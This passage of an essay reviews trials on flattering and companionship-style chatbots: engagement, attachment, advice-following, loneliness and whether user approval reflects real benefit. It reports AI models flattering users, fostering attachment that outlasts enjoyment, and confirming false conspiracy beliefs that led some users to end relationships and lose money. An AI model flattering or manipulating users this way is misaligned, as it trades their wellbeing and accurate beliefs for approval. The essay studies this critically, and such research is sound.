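A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory in advance. They attribute the difference to people finding human understanding inadequate once they get effortless understanding from a chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, but in the flattering group the gap was 0.13 points. If the researchers are right, flattery raises people's standards for being understood, which makes them less satisfied with friends who have not changed. The city's campaign, by contrast, aimed to lower expectations.

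Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied companionship instead of flattery. By adjusting the internal activity of Llama 3.1, a language model, they made five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. Scales run from 0 to 100 except for the last two rows, which rest on standard questionnaires:

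| Outcome | Friendly versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging users found it, first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging users found it, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| How helpful users found it | No clear difference |
| Mood just after talking to it | 2.5 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
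| Emotional health after a month | No clear difference |
| Loneliness and social ties after a month | No clear difference |

Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences in single conversations. A developer who asked for ratings only on the first day would have overestimated how much more engaging people would find the friendly versions a month later. The most extreme version was less popular than the moderately friendly one, much as open flattery was less popular than mild agreement.

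The researchers compare their results to the split between wanting and liking in addiction. About 23 per cent of participants grew sadder at the end of conversations while liking the model less. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. However, sadness is an indirect measure of wanting, and it rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. Better evidence of attachment is that 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model when the trial was over.

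### Advice, loneliness and other benefits

The best evidence on whether people act on AI advice comes from a trial with 2,302 British adults, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice, compared with 60 per cent of the control group. Even when the advice had serious consequences or was hard to reverse, more than 60 per cent said they had followed it.

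People who discussed their problems felt slightly worse than the control group straight afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice said it made them feel better, but so did people who had followed advice about hobbies. About the same share of people in each group became noticeably more depressed or anxious. The trial therefore found neither lasting harm nor lasting benefit beyond that of a pleasant chat. Since the control group also talked to an AI, the trial can't show how people would have done without one. The figures for following advice also depend on what people said they had done.

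Whether people follow such advice depends partly on its quality. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. Some of the advice is also good by standards other than the user's approval. *When AI Gives Advice* describes two studies in which 210 participants with relevant expertise ranked advice from AI models above the most popular advice on Reddit, an online forum, both overall and for effectiveness. They judged only what the advice said, so the rankings don't show what happened to people who took it.

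Ruan and colleagues accept that AI companionship may relieve loneliness for a while. Kirk and colleagues' trial found no effect on loneliness after a month, but both can be true, because an enjoyable evening's conversation is a real benefit to a lonely man even if he is just as lonely the next day. The trial also recruited from the general population, so its average could hide a larger gain among the few who were very lonely. Ruan and colleagues point out that few studies compare using a chatbot with not using one. A 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues, for example, compared typing to a chatbot with speaking to it but had no group without a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues included such a group but focused on comparing the flattering and neutral versions.

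These trials lasted a month at most and used GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. Newer models have since overtaken both, and might flatter people less or do it more skilfully. Most of the measures of benefit are also self-reports, but users who answer a question about loneliness are at least describing their own lives, while those who give a thumbs-up are rating the chatbot.

### Harm, changed preferences and the wish to defer

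When people approve of an assistant that brings them no measurable benefit, it may be harming them, it may have changed what they want, or they may like leaving some decisions to it.

The clearest harm is to people whose false beliefs a chatbot has confirmed. Sharma and colleagues describe users who came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, confronted the supposed conspirators, ended relationships and lost money. Most still believed the story and did not regret acting on it. Their approval is not evidence that they benefited, and the lost relationships and money are good reason to think they did not. Such cases are so rare that they would barely affect the average in a trial of 2,000 people, so a trial that finds no average harm does not rule them out.

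The clearest evidence of changed preferences comes from Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which a month with a friendly version of the model made people more interested in AI companionship. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no such effect a month later. Becoming more interested in AI companionship is not a harm in itself, any more than coming to love jazz is. A desire theorist could even count it as a gain if people then got the companionship they wanted and stayed attracted to it. But many became more attached to the model while enjoying it less, so some of their wish for it may have been the kind of joyless urge that Heathwood discounts. It would also matter if the new interest displaced time with friends. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of that in three weeks, but years of use might have a different effect.

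Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings may also reflect a robust human desire to defer. They do not consider deferring a problem in itself, since children defer to parents and patients to doctors. A nurse who is tired of arguing with her landlord might let an assistant write all her letters to him, check that each one expresses what she means before sending it, and be glad a year later that she did. The users who regretted sending messages written by Claude had also deferred, but they soon wished they had trusted their own intuition.

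To count as settled, a wish to defer should last, even after the person learns what the assistant does and what the alternatives are like. Ibrahim and colleagues tested part of this by letting 500 people try the flattering, neutral and challenging versions without labels. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6 per cent of them to continue with, well above the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. These people were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. That is a real preference for feeling understood, and satisfying it may have some value. But participants had only three exchanges with each version and did not know that one was designed to agree with them.

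Cheng and colleagues told participants at the end of the live experiment whether their chatbot had been set up to agree or disagree with them. Researchers could test fairly cheaply how much of the approval depended on not knowing this by asking for a second rating at that point and a third a few months later. Someone who still preferred the flattering version would have a good claim to be choosing it for herself. The claim would be weaker if she had confided in a similar assistant every day for ten years, because by then it might have shaped the standards by which she judged it.
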